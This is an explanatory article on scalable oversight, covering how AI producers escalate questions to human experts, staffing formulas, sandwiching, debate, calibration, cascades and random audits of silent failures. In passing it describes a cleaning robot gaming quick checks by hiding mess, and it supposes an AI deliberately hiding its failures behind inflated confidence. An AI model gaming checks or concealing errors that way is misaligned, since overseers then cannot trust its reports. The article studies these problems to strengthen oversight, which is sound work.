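# Scalable oversight with AI producers and human expert consultants

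## What AI producers and human consultants are

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not do or check unaided. In one arrangement, based on how firms have long used their specialists, AI systems do the work and human experts answer only the questions that the systems cannot settle or that checking shows to be decisive. Economists have modelled the human version since about 2000, and AI researchers have worked on the oversight problem since 2016, but the two groups rarely cite each other.

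Contract review is a good example. A large company may have thousands of supplier agreements and a handful of lawyers. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a system for such a company, built on large language models (LLMs). The system looks up similar clauses in the company's older contracts, classifies each new clause as acceptable or not, and drafts revisions to the unacceptable ones. Human experts make the final decision on edge cases and high-stakes clauses. Some commercial tools approve compliant agreements with no person involved, according to Dynamic Business' *Tech Tuesday*, although a buyer's guide is weak evidence of how well they do it. The lawyers are left mostly with questions of judgment. Software can detect that a liability limit is one year's fees instead of two, as Solicitors Journal's *Why Agentic AI makes human judgment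 more important* points out, but whether one year is tolerable depends on the risks of the particular deal.

The *producer* is the AI system that attempts the task first. The *consultant* is the human expert who answers the questions that producers refer to them. Referring a question to the consultant is called *escalation*. The *judge* is the person or weaker model that decides at the end of a structured argument, either between two AIs or between one AI and its questioner. The same lawyer can be a consultant when a producer asks her what an unusual indemnity means, and a judge when two models argue in front of her about whether a contract contains one.

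Producers also make mistakes that they do not flag, called *silent failures*, and these never reach the consultant. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives an invented example in which a junior lawyer working with an AI assistant approves what looks like a standard liability cap of twelve months' fees. The junior does not know that the firm insists on a different structure for top-tier clients like this one. A partner happens to read the clause ninety minutes before the agreement must go out and raises the cap to twenty-four months. If the junior were an AI producer and the partner were a consultant who saw only escalated questions, the agreement would go out with the wrong cap.

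### Why experts cannot check everything

Experts cannot check every output because frequent human evaluation costs too much and some outputs are too complex for people to evaluate. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives both reasons.

*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) estimates that a legal expert needs three to four minutes on average to review one AI answer to a legal question. At that pace, ten thousand answers would take between 500 and 670 hours. Having a language model sort the answers first would save an estimated 30 per cent or so of the total time across nine reviews that took people between 7.5 and 15 hours each, but the hours would still grow in proportion to the output. In Mondaq's *AI Didn't Replace Lawyers. It Gave Us The 48-Page Contract*, a practising lawyer complains that producing legal text has become almost free while judgment is as expensive as ever. *Some Simple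 Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that once execution is cheap, verification becomes the limiting constraint. It also warns against letting AI do all the verifying, because an AI auditor with the same background assumptions as the producer will tend to miss the same things.

The other reason is that the expert could not judge some outputs even with unlimited time. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. Go at least has a final score, while contracts and medical advice have no similar score to check.

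*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay on an AI-safety forum, argues that people think too much about incomprehensible outputs and too little about outputs that are expensive to check. An organisation that oversees many actions must set a budget for each, perhaps a few minutes of somebody's time, and that budget determines how subtle a flaw it can find. The essay considers it implausible that a dangerous action by the first really transformative systems would escape a review that used the whole project's money, but very plausible that it would escape a review on the ordinary budget. The distinction between incomprehensible and expensive outputs disappears when an action is so subtle that checking it would cost more than the whole project. The argument depends on a guess about how far ahead of people those first systems will be, so it weakens as systems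 improve.

Escalation helps directly when expert time is scarce, because the experts see fewer and better questions. But if a question is beyond the experts, escalating it only means that they make the error instead, so somebody must first turn it into questions they can answer.

### Two literatures and one awkward word

The older source of the idea is management by exception, in which subordinates deal with routine matters and superiors see only the exceptions. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, gave it an economic model in which production workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems and specialised problem solvers take the rarer or harder ones. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, describe how economists have since used such models to study wage inequality, the growth of firms and offshoring,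 among other topics.

The other source is machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) introduced scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with the example of a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, its training score would reflect how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. That takes too long to do for every training example, so training relies on quick substitutes, such as checking whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can score well on those by hiding the mess. They suggested combining frequent quick checks with a small number of true evaluations. In the most interesting version, the robot itself requests the evaluations that would teach it most, which is an early form of escalation.

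In the cleaning example, the user can tell a clean office from a dirty one, and the only obstacle is the time and effort of checking. Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. This definition also covers outputs that experts can't evaluate. A few works draw on both traditions or come close to doing so. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) considers hierarchies of AI systems that send queries upward, with people either only at the top or at most levels. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) connects scalable oversight with economists' work on agents who monitor one another.

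The economics and AI oversight literatures use "consultant" in opposite senses. In the model in *Optimal Contracting and the Organization of Knowledge* (Fuchs, Garicano and Rayo, 2015), people specialise in production or consulting. A producer tries a problem alone and, if she fails, may ask a consultant, who spends no time on production. The producer in this model knows that she has failed, but AI producers often do not, so silent failures need separate treatment. In oversight research, *consultancy* is a protocol in which one AI, the "consultant", argues for an answer to a person or weaker model, who decides. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses the word this way.

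Both senses of "consultant" refer to the party that is supposed to know more. The economists want to avoid wasting the consultant's time, while the oversight researchers worry that the judge will believe the consultant too readily. From here on, "consultant" means the human expert, and the AI that argues in a consultancy is the *AI adviser*. "Consultancy" keeps its meaning from oversight research, so a consultancy need not include a consultant.

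### Sandwiching

To find out whether an oversight method works, a researcher needs *ground truth*, the correct answer, known independently of the people and systems being tested. This is hard to get when the task is by definition too hard for the supervisor. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, which she called *sandwiching*. The researcher picks a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less able group supervises the model using the method being tested. The more able group, the experts, takes no part until the end, when it supplies the ground truth.

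Cotra's leading example was medical advice. A group of people with no medical training tries to get consistently good advice out of a language model, and clinicians then grade the advice the group accepted. Bowman and colleagues specify that the non-experts may not use anything experts have already written, including the medical literature. They describe the work as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts adjust the model until they are satisfied, and the experts compare the result with a model they supervised themselves. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method and repeat the experiment. The goal is a method that works the first time without the experts' verdict, because no such verdict will be available for a system that surpasses every expert.

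Their own experiment relaxed the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of expert graders. Answer keys are cheap, but they cannot show how much better an expert would have done with the same model.

One reader of Cotra's essay objected that the sandwich problem is centuries old, giving the example of a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract but knows little law, and so relies on a lawyer who knows the law but not what she wants. The reader doubted that the two usually produce as good a contract as an owner who is also an expert in contract law would, and concluded that no good solution exists in practice. This argument rests on experience rather than measurement, but it suggests that passing a sandwiching test would be a real achievement. Cotra herself raised the separate problem of what to do once a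 model surpasses all humans at a task and sandwiching is no longer possible. She initially assumed that methods that had worked across several sandwiched domains would have a good chance of continuing to work.

A legal department could run a version of the test by having trainees supervise the contract system and partners grade the results. If partners also serve as consultants in the arrangement being tested, the department needs other graders or an independent record of the right answers, because otherwise the consultants' mistakes would count as correct.

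### Three protocols

*Recursive decomposition* splits a hard question into easier ones, and splits those again until someone can answer each piece. *Amplification* is answering the hard question by combining the answers to the easier ones. An AI producer deciding whether a contract exposes the company to unlimited loss might ask separately whether a cap exists and what the cap excludes, and escalate only the second question to a human consultant.

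In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge. Each has a reason to expose the other's errors, and proponents hope the argument narrows to a point small enough for the judge to settle.

In *consultancy*, a single AI adviser argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. Zhang and colleagues credit the method to Michael and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate. It is also close to how most people already use a chatbot, since a user typically has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

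### Oversight in training and in use

All three protocols can serve two purposes. During training, the overseer's verdict is a signal used to change the model. Once the model is in use, the verdict determines whether somebody acts on a particular answer, and the model stays the same. Much of the research has aimed at the first purpose, while Zhang and colleagues study the second. Proofs about one do not automatically apply to the other. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that formal work on oversight offers ways to certify a solution but neglects how a model learns the right function.

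Errors do different kinds of harm in training and in use. One wrong label among thousands does little harm to training if the wrong labels are scattered. If they share a bias, the model can learn it and apply it to every contract it later reads. In use, a wrong acceptance damages only one contract, but that client bears the whole loss, however accurate the system is on average. This is why the central theorem in Zhang and colleagues limits the probability of accepting *each* false claim, rather than an average over tasks, whatever the AI says in the claim's defence. The theorem takes as given how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the human carries out the check wrongly, so anyone who applies it has to justify both numbers. Adding checks also has a drawback, because each one gives a true claim another chance to fail.

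Spot checks can measure how often an AI producer makes mistakes while still missing most of them. Suppose a contract has forty clauses, one of them bad, and a lawyer reads four at random. She has a one in ten chance of finding the bad one. Reading four clauses in each of a thousand such contracts would give a good estimate of how often clauses go wrong, which is useful for deciding whether the producer needs more training, but it would leave about nine hundred bad contracts in force.

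*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* distinguishes low throughput, where the budget buys too few verdicts, from high latency, where the verdicts come too late. A slow consultant holds up every agent waiting for permission to act. For example, an agent with an agreement due at nine in the evening cannot wait until morning for a verdict. Late verdicts also hurt continuous training, but there an organisation has more room to trade quantity for quality. The essay leaves open whether larger models learn more from each example. If they do, it may be worth buying far fewer verdicts and spending much more on each, which would affect how many consultants a training programme needs.

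One answer from a consultant can serve both purposes. In the scenario from *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, the partner corrects the liability cap before the contract goes out and tags the correction as a missed escalation. The number of these tags over a quarter becomes the firm's most useful guide to what its juniors still need to learn.

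## How many AI systems one expert can serve

How many AI producers one expert can serve depends on how often they fail and how much of her time each question takes. Economists worked out the formula for human workers, and it applies to AI producers with some changes.

### The formula

In Garicano's model of 2000, workers start out alike and pay to acquire knowledge. Fuchs and colleagues keep the production side of that model but give each person a fixed amount of knowledge, which simplifies the arithmetic. Every task contains one problem, whose difficulty *x* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Nobody knows *x* in advance. A producer with knowledge *z* solves every problem with difficulty below *z*, so a producer with *z* = 0.8 solves 80 per cent of its problems. Each attempt takes one unit of the producer's time. A solved problem is worth one dollar and an unsolved one is worth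 nothing.

A producer that fails can ask a consultant with knowledge *m*, who can solve any problem of difficulty below *m*. Each question takes a fraction *h* of the consultant's unit of time. If the unit is an eight-hour day and *h* is 0.1, a question takes her 48 minutes and she can answer ten a day.

A producer fails with probability 1 − *z*, so *n* producers send the consultant *n*(1 − *z*) questions on average. Answering them takes *hn*(1 − *z*) of her time. She is fully busy when this equals 1, which gives the number of producers she can serve:

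*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

The producer passes the problems it can't solve to the consultant, so the team solves every problem easier than *m*, and its expected output is *n* × *m*. The consultant's own success rate is lower than *m* because she sees only the harder problems, those with difficulties between *z* and 1. She can solve the ones between *z* and *m*, so her success rate is (*m* − *z*)/(1 − *z*).

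### Better producers send up harder questions

The table applies these formulas to an expert with *m* = 0.95 and *h* = 0.1. The last column gives the extra problems solved compared with the same producers working without her.

| Producer's knowledge *z* | Producers served | Questions per day | Share she solves | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 90% | 9.0 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 10 | 75% | 7.5 |
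| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 0.94 | 167 | 10 | 17% | 1.7 |

The expert handles ten questions a day in every row. As the producers improve, the questions come from more tasks and get harder. At *z* = 0.8 she serves 50 producers and solves three-quarters of their questions. At *z* = 0.9 she serves 100 and solves half. The share she solves falls because better AI leaves her the harder questions, so a manager who judged experts by that share would wrongly conclude that they were getting worse.

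When *z* is about 0.945, the expert serves about 180 producers. If *z* rises further, she adds less by consulting than the 0.95 problems a day she would solve by doing tasks herself.

The formula assumes that a producer spends the expert's whole unit of time on one task, but AI systems are much faster than that. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI models work 10 to 100 times faster than people. So it is safer to read *n* as a number of tasks. If one AI agent finishes ten tasks in the expert's day, an expert who can support 50 tasks a day can support only five such agents.

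The formula also leaves out queues and idle time, as Ide and Talamàs acknowledge in *The Turing Valley* (2026). With 50 producers that each fail a fifth of the time, the expert gets ten questions a day on average, but on about two days in five she gets more than ten, and she has no slack to clear the backlog. With 40 producers she would get more than ten on only about one day in six, so a sensible manager would stop well short of the calculated maximum.

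Errors in measuring *z* matter more as producers improve. Suppose a company believes its system has *z* = 0.8 and gives the expert 50 tasks, but the true value is 0.75. She receives 12.5 questions and lacks time to answer a fifth of them. If the company believes *z* is 0.9 and the true value is 0.85, its 100 tasks generate 15 questions and a third go unanswered. A system that concealed half its failures would cause the opposite mistake, since the expert would appear to have time for twice as many tasks.

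### Who should produce and who should consult

Fuchs and colleagues also work out how a planner who could see everybody's knowledge would assign people to jobs. The most knowledgeable should consult, because a consultant applies her knowledge to 1/*h* problems and a producer applies hers to one. The least knowledgeable should produce and have a consultant to ask for help, because the problems they can't solve are often fairly easy. People in the middle may do best as self-employed producers who never ask for help, because the problems they can't solve are hard even for a consultant and they know too little to consult well themselves.

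For example, suppose that people's knowledge runs evenly from 0 to 1 and that *h* is 0.8, so answering a question takes nearly as long as doing a task. The planner's equations then put the two cut-offs at about 0.58 and 0.67. The bottom 58 per cent produce with support, the next 9 per cent work alone and the top third consult. Quicker consultations shrink the middle group, and Ide and Talamàs find that with this spread of knowledge nobody works alone unless *h* exceeds 0.75. Under the same equations, roughly the top 5 per cent would consult if *h* were 0.1.

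The planner also pairs the best consultants with the best producers. Suppose a department has two experts, with *m* = 0.99 and *m* = 0.95, and two AI systems, with *z* = 0.9 and *z* = 0.8. Assigning the stronger expert to the stronger system yields 99 + 47.5 = 146.5 solved problems, and the reverse yields 95 + 49.5 = 144.5. The best lawyer should back the better system rather than the one that makes more mistakes, because her extra knowledge is worth more on the hard questions that the better system sends up. This assignment assumes that everyone's knowledge is visible. In a real market people can misstate it, and Fuchs and colleagues design contracts that deal with this.

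### What changes when AI enters

Ide and Talamàs add AI to the model as a technology that turns computing power into agents, all with the same knowledge. An agent can work on tasks or act as a solver, answering other workers' questions. No firm uses AI in both roles, because the AI solver couldn't solve any problem that the AI worker couldn't. In the arrangement that matters for oversight, AI agents do the tasks and a human solves the problems they can't.

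The effect on people depends on whether the AI has the knowledge of former workers or former solvers. Ide and Talamàs call the first kind "basic" AI, and it moves people from routine work into problem-solving. The second kind, "advanced" AI, moves the weakest solvers back into routine work. According to the 2024 version of their paper, firms become smaller and less productive with basic AI, and larger and more productive with advanced AI. When AI does tasks, the most knowledgeable human solvers always help it rather than human workers, because it is at least as good as any human worker. With basic AI, the remaining human workers must therefore take their questions to less knowledgeable people than before.

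Computing power is plentiful in this model, so there are more agents than people can support, and some agents work with no human behind them. This does no harm in the model because a failure is worth zero, but it could do a lot of harm in contract work. If the agent sends out its failures as finished work, and each one costs *L* times what a correct answer earns, running it alone is profitable only when *L* is below *z*/(1 − *z*). That limit is four for *z* = 0.8 and nine for *z* = 0.9. A missing liability cap could easily cost more than nine times what a correct answer earns.

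Ide and Talamàs also consider a rule that AI may only advise, which would keep a person on every task. The least knowledgeable people gain most under this rule, since they get cheap help from AI and don't have to compete with it. Total output is lower than when AI can also do the tasks, because some computing power goes unused.

The agents in that model either solve a problem or produce nothing, so nobody needs to check their work. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), the AI can fail silently, and people spend time finding and correcting these failures. The rate of silent failures does not automatically fall as the AI becomes more capable.

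A small addition to the earlier formula shows how much checking matters. If the expert spends *c* on every output as well as *h* on every question, she can serve

*n* = 1 / (*c* + *h*(1 − *z*))

producers. Let *c* be 0.01, about five minutes of an eight-hour day, which is a little more than the *LeMAJ* estimate for reviewing one legal answer. The number of producers falls from 50 to 33 at *z* = 0.8, and from 100 to 50 at *z* = 0.9. However good the producers become, it can never exceed 1/*c*, or 100. At that point the only ways to go further are to check faster or to leave some outputs unchecked.

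In the model of Xu and colleagues, junior staff can do much of the checking. When AI takes over workers' tasks, the firm hires fewer but more knowledgeable juniors, because only someone who knows the field can spot a plausible mistake. As the AI improves, the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises. This ratio counts only human workers, so it can fall even while each expert supports more AI output. In the early stage, AI replaces junior labour but leaves experts with about as much work as before, so Xu and colleagues advise firms not to cut senior staff in advance. These results come from a model, and although they fit recent employment data, other explanations could fit the data too.

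### When the AI knows things the expert does not

So far we have assumed that the expert has all of her producers' knowledge and more, which economists call *nested* knowledge. This assumption is reasonable for a law partner and a trainee, but poor for a partner and a language model, which may have learned more case law than she has but have very little information about what her client will tolerate.

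In Ide and Talamàs's *The Turing Valley*, each problem has two kinds of difficulty, and solving it requires enough knowledge of both. The AI is stronger in one and the human in the other. The paper also assumes that each question takes the human a full unit of time, to rule out any gain from questions being quicker than tasks.

In their numerical example, applied to 100 problems, both the AI and the human can solve 10, only the AI can solve another 30, only the human can solve 20, and neither can solve the remaining 40. The AI is better on average, solving 40 to the human's 30. But if the AI goes first and passes on its 60 failures, the human solves 20 of them, and together they solve 60. If the human's knowledge were nested within the AI's, with the same averages, the AI could solve all 30 of her problems and she would add nothing. So a human can help an AI that is better on average if she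 can solve some problems it can't.

It may still be a poor use of her time. In the example she solves a third of the AI's failures and 30 per cent of fresh problems, so she does slightly better by taking the failures. The general condition is

Pr(human succeeds | AI fails) > Pr(human succeeds)

where the left side is her success rate on the problems that defeated the AI. If a question takes only a fraction *h* of the time that a task takes, she can attempt 1/*h* of them instead of one task, and the condition is much easier to meet. At *h* = 0.1, the human in the example should take the AI's failures as long as she can solve more than 3 per cent of them.

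To work out the expert's success rate on the AI's failures, an organisation needs the AI's score alone and the score of the two together. Separate test scores for the AI and the expert are not enough. If the AI scores 40% alone and 60% with the expert, it fails 60% of the time alone, and the expert's success rate on those failures is (60 − 40)/60, or one third. Ide and Talamàs point out that studies of human–AI teams often report only the difference, here 20 points, which can be misleading when the AI goes first.

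To see why, suppose the AI improves where the human used to be stronger. It learns to solve 47 per cent of the problems that only she could solve and 53 per cent of those that neither could, one of the cases their example allows. The AI alone now solves about 71 problems in 100, and the two together solve about 81. Her contribution has fallen from 20 points to about 11. But only 29 problems now reach her, and she solves 36 per cent of them, up from 33, because the AI has removed a larger share of the problems she can't solve than of those she can.

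This is the opposite of what happens in the nested model, where better producers always escalate harder questions. But if the two percentages are swapped, her success rate falls to about 31 per cent. A legal department can't tell from theory which case it is in, so it would have to measure its experts' success on escalated questions again after each upgrade of the AI.

These figures also assume that the expert must solve an escalated problem by herself. If she could combine her knowledge with the AI's partial work, they could solve some problems that neither could solve alone, such as a clause that depends on both an obscure precedent and the client's appetite for risk. Ide and Talamàs show that when the two can combine their knowledge perfectly, improving the AI in its weak area always lowers the success rate on escalated questions, because the expert would have helped to solve every problem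 the AI stops sending. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who finds current AI tools very bad at producing partial progress. If he is right, most current arrangements are closer to the case in which the expert starts from scratch.

### Present review loads

Software development gives some idea of actual workloads, because people now review a great deal of AI-written code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, writes that Anthropic reported its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company. The title of *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a longitudinal study of an "Enterprise 2x Mandate", describes the same problem.

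The Decoder connects the bottleneck with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If writing takes 90 per cent of the time needed for a change and review takes 10 per cent, writing eight times faster makes the whole process less than five times faster. Even instant writing would make it only ten times faster.

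Experts could stop reviewing everything and answer only escalated questions, but in the nested model an eightfold increase in tasks per expert is very demanding. The number of tasks per expert is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so going from 50 tasks to 400 requires failures to fall from 20 per cent to 2.5 per cent, or *z* = 0.975. The expert in the worked example has *m* = 0.95, so she could not answer any of the questions such a system escalated. An organisation in that position would need better experts, quicker consultations or experts whose knowledge differs from the AI's.

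A team that keeps reviewing everything has only an eighth as much time for each line, unless it hires more reviewers.

However, the eightfold figure does not measure useful output. Kwa concludes that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, but this assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and his conclusion. If AI systems write longer code to do the same job, reviewers have to read more code for the same result.

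### Where the next experts come from

The staffing formula takes the supply of experts as given. In most professions, people become experts by doing routine work for years, and AI producers take over this work first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the result the "Missing Junior Loop". Automating entry-level work saves money now but leaves fewer people able to check AI output later. The paper also describes the "Codifier's Curse", in which senior professionals turn their experience into training data for the systems that will replace them.

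The worked example suggests why a firm might stop training juniors even if it values experts. A junior who solves 60 per cent of her tasks sends up 0.4 questions per task. Her questions take twice as much of the expert's time as those of an AI producer with *z* = 0.8, and four times as much as those of one with *z* = 0.9. As the AI improves, the junior takes more of the expert's time relative to the AI, while the benefit of training her comes years later, possibly to another firm.

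Junior employment has already fallen in some places, according to two studies cited by Xu and colleagues. A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others found that early-career employment fell by about 13 per cent after 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment held steady or rose. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 to 10 per cent within six quarters, mostly by hiring less. Neither result shows that there will be too few experts, since a firm might hire fewer juniors and train them better.

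Reports from the professions differ on how AI affects junior staff. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey in which lawyers working on mergers said that automated document review had freed juniors for client work and legal analysis, which sounds like good training. They also cite research in investment banking by Beane and Anthony, who found junior analysts increasingly distanced from senior partners as AI took over tasks that once involved them. Ide and Talamàs's model predicts the second pattern when basic AI takes up the best experts' time. But the model holds everyone's knowledge fixed, so it can't show whether those juniors learn less.

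A shortage of experts would also take a long time to appear. Suppose it takes ten years to train a consultant, who then works for twenty. If firms halve their junior hiring today, the number of consultants stays the same for ten years and then falls steadily, reaching half its old level after another twenty. If a firm noticed the shortage in year eleven and restored its junior hiring, the first of the additional juniors would not qualify until year twenty-one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that practice on AI-generated cases could shorten the training.

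## Deciding which questions go to the experts

The staffing formula assumes that a producer knows when it has failed, but AI producers often don't. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to estimate their chances of success. Some agents predicted a 77 per cent success rate but succeeded on only 22 per cent of their tasks. A manager who relied on those predictions would plan for 23 failures in every hundred tasks and get 78. So an organisation needs more than the producer's own estimate to decide which answers to send to an expert.

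### The escalation rule

An organisation should escalate a question when the loss it expects from the AI's answer exceeds the cost of asking the expert plus the loss it expects from her answer. Let *p* be the probability that the AI's answer is wrong, *e* the probability that the expert's answer is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong answer and *C* the cost of her time. The rule is to escalate when

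*pL* > *C* + *eL*

or, equivalently, when (*p* − *e*)*L* > *C*. The left side of the second version is what her advice is expected to save. Here are three invented contract questions, each of which would take $100 of a lawyer's time:

| Question | AI wrong | Expert wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected saving | Escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How a court would read an untested clause | 45% | 45% | $50,000 | $0 | No |
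| Notice period on a small order | 40% | 10% | $200 | $60 | No |
| Liability cap for a major supplier | 5% | 1% | $50,000 | $2,000 | Yes |

If the company sent the lawyer the questions the AI was least sure of first, the untested clause would top the list, even though the lawyer would do no better on it than the AI. The liability cap, the only one of the three worth asking about, would come last.

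The expert's error rate in this rule is her rate on questions like the one at hand, not her average over all questions. If she is fully booked, asking her one question means not asking her another, so the cost *C* is the value of the question she drops, which may be far more than her wages.

### Confidence scores

A legal department can estimate what an error would cost and what its lawyers charge, but the probability that a particular AI answer is wrong is much harder to estimate. The simplest method is to get a confidence score for each answer and send the expert every answer that scores below a threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces this method to Chow's 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. A single threshold works well if all errors are equally costly and the expert is equally good at everything.

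Confidence scores are *calibrated* if they match the success rate, so that 80 per cent of the answers scored at 80 per cent are right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of asking agents for their confidence, and all three gave scores that were consistently too high. The scores were still useful for ranking answers by reliability. To use them as probabilities, an organisation has to correct them against past results. If answers scored at 90 per cent have been right 70 per cent of the time, it should treat a score of 90 per cent as 70 per cent. A ranking is enough for a department that gives its lawyer the ten most doubtful answers each day, as long as the answers have similar stakes. But weighing a 5 per cent chance of losing $50,000 against a $100 fee requires a calibrated probability.

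One suggested cause of the overconfidence is that agents tend to justify a course of action once they have committed to it. The results of Kaddour and colleagues fit this explanation. Agents' estimates before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews afterwards, even though the agents knew less beforehand. The difference was not always significant. Asking the agents to look for bugs gave the best calibration. Tools can make overconfidence worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found this for web search, where agents trust noisy results too much.

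Several groups have tried to train better confidence scores. *The Confidence Dichotomy* rewards agents for calibration as well as accuracy. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent to estimate, at every step, whether the whole task will succeed. Training already reveals which attempts succeeded, so no additional labeling is needed. An early warning could let a producer escalate before wasting much work. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead uses a separate model that examines everything the agent did, because a final answer can look fine even if a search went wrong halfway through.

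### Learning to defer, and asking a second model

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how good the expert is. *Learning to defer* (Madras et al., 2018; Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) includes the expert's error rate in the system's training objective. Suppose the AI has a 70 per cent chance of being right about either an indemnity or a data-protection clause, while the company's lawyer gets 95 per cent of indemnities and 65 per cent of data-protection clauses right. A threshold of 75 per cent would send her both questions, but a system that has learned her error rates would send her only the indemnity. To learn those rates, the system needs records of her answers to both kinds of question, along with the correct answers, and it needs new records whenever she improves or somebody else takes over.

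A system can also ask a second model and escalate when the two disagree. This works without confidence scores, but it depends on the models making different mistakes, and models trained on similar data probably share many. Suppose each of two models gets 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on about 40 questions, so comparing them exposes 160 of the first model's 200 errors. If they share 100 mistakes, the comparison exposes only 100. The models also disagree on 200 questions instead of 320, so the system looks more reliable to the expert even though she misses 100 of the first model's errors instead of 40.

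### Cascades with a guaranteed rate of agreement

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to choose confidence thresholds so that the accepted answers agree with most people at a rate the user sets in advance. A threshold picked by feel offers no such assurance. In the paper's system, a cheap model first compares two texts, such as two summaries of the same post, and chooses the better one. If its confidence is below the threshold, a stronger model tries, and if the strongest model is also unsure, the system gives no answer. It never escalates a question to a person.

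To set the thresholds, they used a few hundred comparisons, usually 500, for which they knew what people preferred. They started with a very strict threshold and lowered it in steps. At each step they counted how often the accepted answers disagreed with people, and then calculated how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be. They stopped before this upper limit passed the user's tolerance, α. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

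Pr(model agrees with the human majority | model answers) ≥ 1 − α

where δ is the accepted risk that the calibration sample was misleading.

The upper limit is far above the simple rate when the sample is small. One disagreement in 20 accepted answers is a rate of 5 per cent, but with δ at 10 per cent the upper limit is about 18 per cent. Ten disagreements in 200 is the same rate, but the upper limit is below 8 per cent. In a test on summaries with a target of 90 per cent agreement, GPT-4 with a threshold based on the simple rate met the target in 47.5 per cent of 1,000 random splits of the data. The cascade met it in 90.8 per cent of the splits, in line with the theorem, and answered about 56 per cent of the comparisons.

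The guarantee covers agreement with people, so the system can be wrong when most people are wrong. It applies to the accepted answers as a group, so a contract system with 90 per cent agreement overall could still make most of its mistakes on one type of clause. It also requires future cases to resemble the calibration sample, although it held in a test on texts from models not represented in that sample.

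Somebody also has to handle the comparisons the cascade declines, which were 44 per cent of the total in the summary test. In a separate test on chatbot answers, Jung and colleagues found that people disagreed more about the declined cases. On average, 82 per cent sided with the majority on those, against 90 per cent on the accepted ones. A single expert's opinion is therefore weaker evidence on the questions such a system would send her.

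### Silent failures and random audits

All of these methods miss some errors. Suppose a producer gives 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 wrong, and the system flags 70 per cent of the wrong answers and 5 per cent of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Right answers | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The experts see 180 answers, and 60 wrong ones pass without a flag. If the experts fix 75 per cent of the flagged errors and don't spoil any right answers, they correct 105. That leaves 95 errors, made up of 35 that were flagged but not fixed and the 60 that were never flagged. The error rate falls from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. If the experts fixed every flagged error, it would still be 6 per cent.

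The company in this example would not know about the 60 silent failures. It knows that the system flagged 180 answers and that the experts changed 105 of them, but those figures would be the same whether there were 10 silent failures or 300. To find out, somebody has to check a random sample of the answers that the system did not flag.

A random audit of 5 per cent of the 820 unflagged answers covers 41 of them and finds about three errors. Correcting three errors is a small benefit, but the error rate of 7.3 per cent also gives an estimate of 60 silent failures among all 820. At five minutes per answer, the audit takes less than half a day.

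The estimate from a single audit is very rough. If the audit finds three errors, the true number of silent failures could plausibly be from about 13 to 160. After ten batches of the same size, with 30 errors in 410 audited answers, the range narrows to between about 40 and 85 per batch. A company that wants a useful figure should therefore pool its audits over time, starting a new pool whenever it changes the AI. It can also audit a larger share of answers about liability caps than about notice periods, as long as it accounts for the different sampling rates when estimating the total.

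The auditor makes mistakes too. If she notices only three-quarters of the errors, she will find two or three on average, and the estimate of silent failures will be about 45 instead of 60. Her job is also tedious, since 93 per cent of the answers she checks are fine, and that share rises as the AI improves. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists this as an open problem, because people find it difficult to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is good. Planting known errors among the audited answers is one way to measure how many she misses.

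Another advantage of random selection is that it doesn't depend on the producer's honesty. If an AI system deliberately hid its failures behind high confidence scores, every method based on those scores would fail, but a random audit would still sample the hidden failures at the same rate as everything else. The auditor would then have to recognise errors that the system had tried to disguise.

### Giving people the AI's uncertain cases

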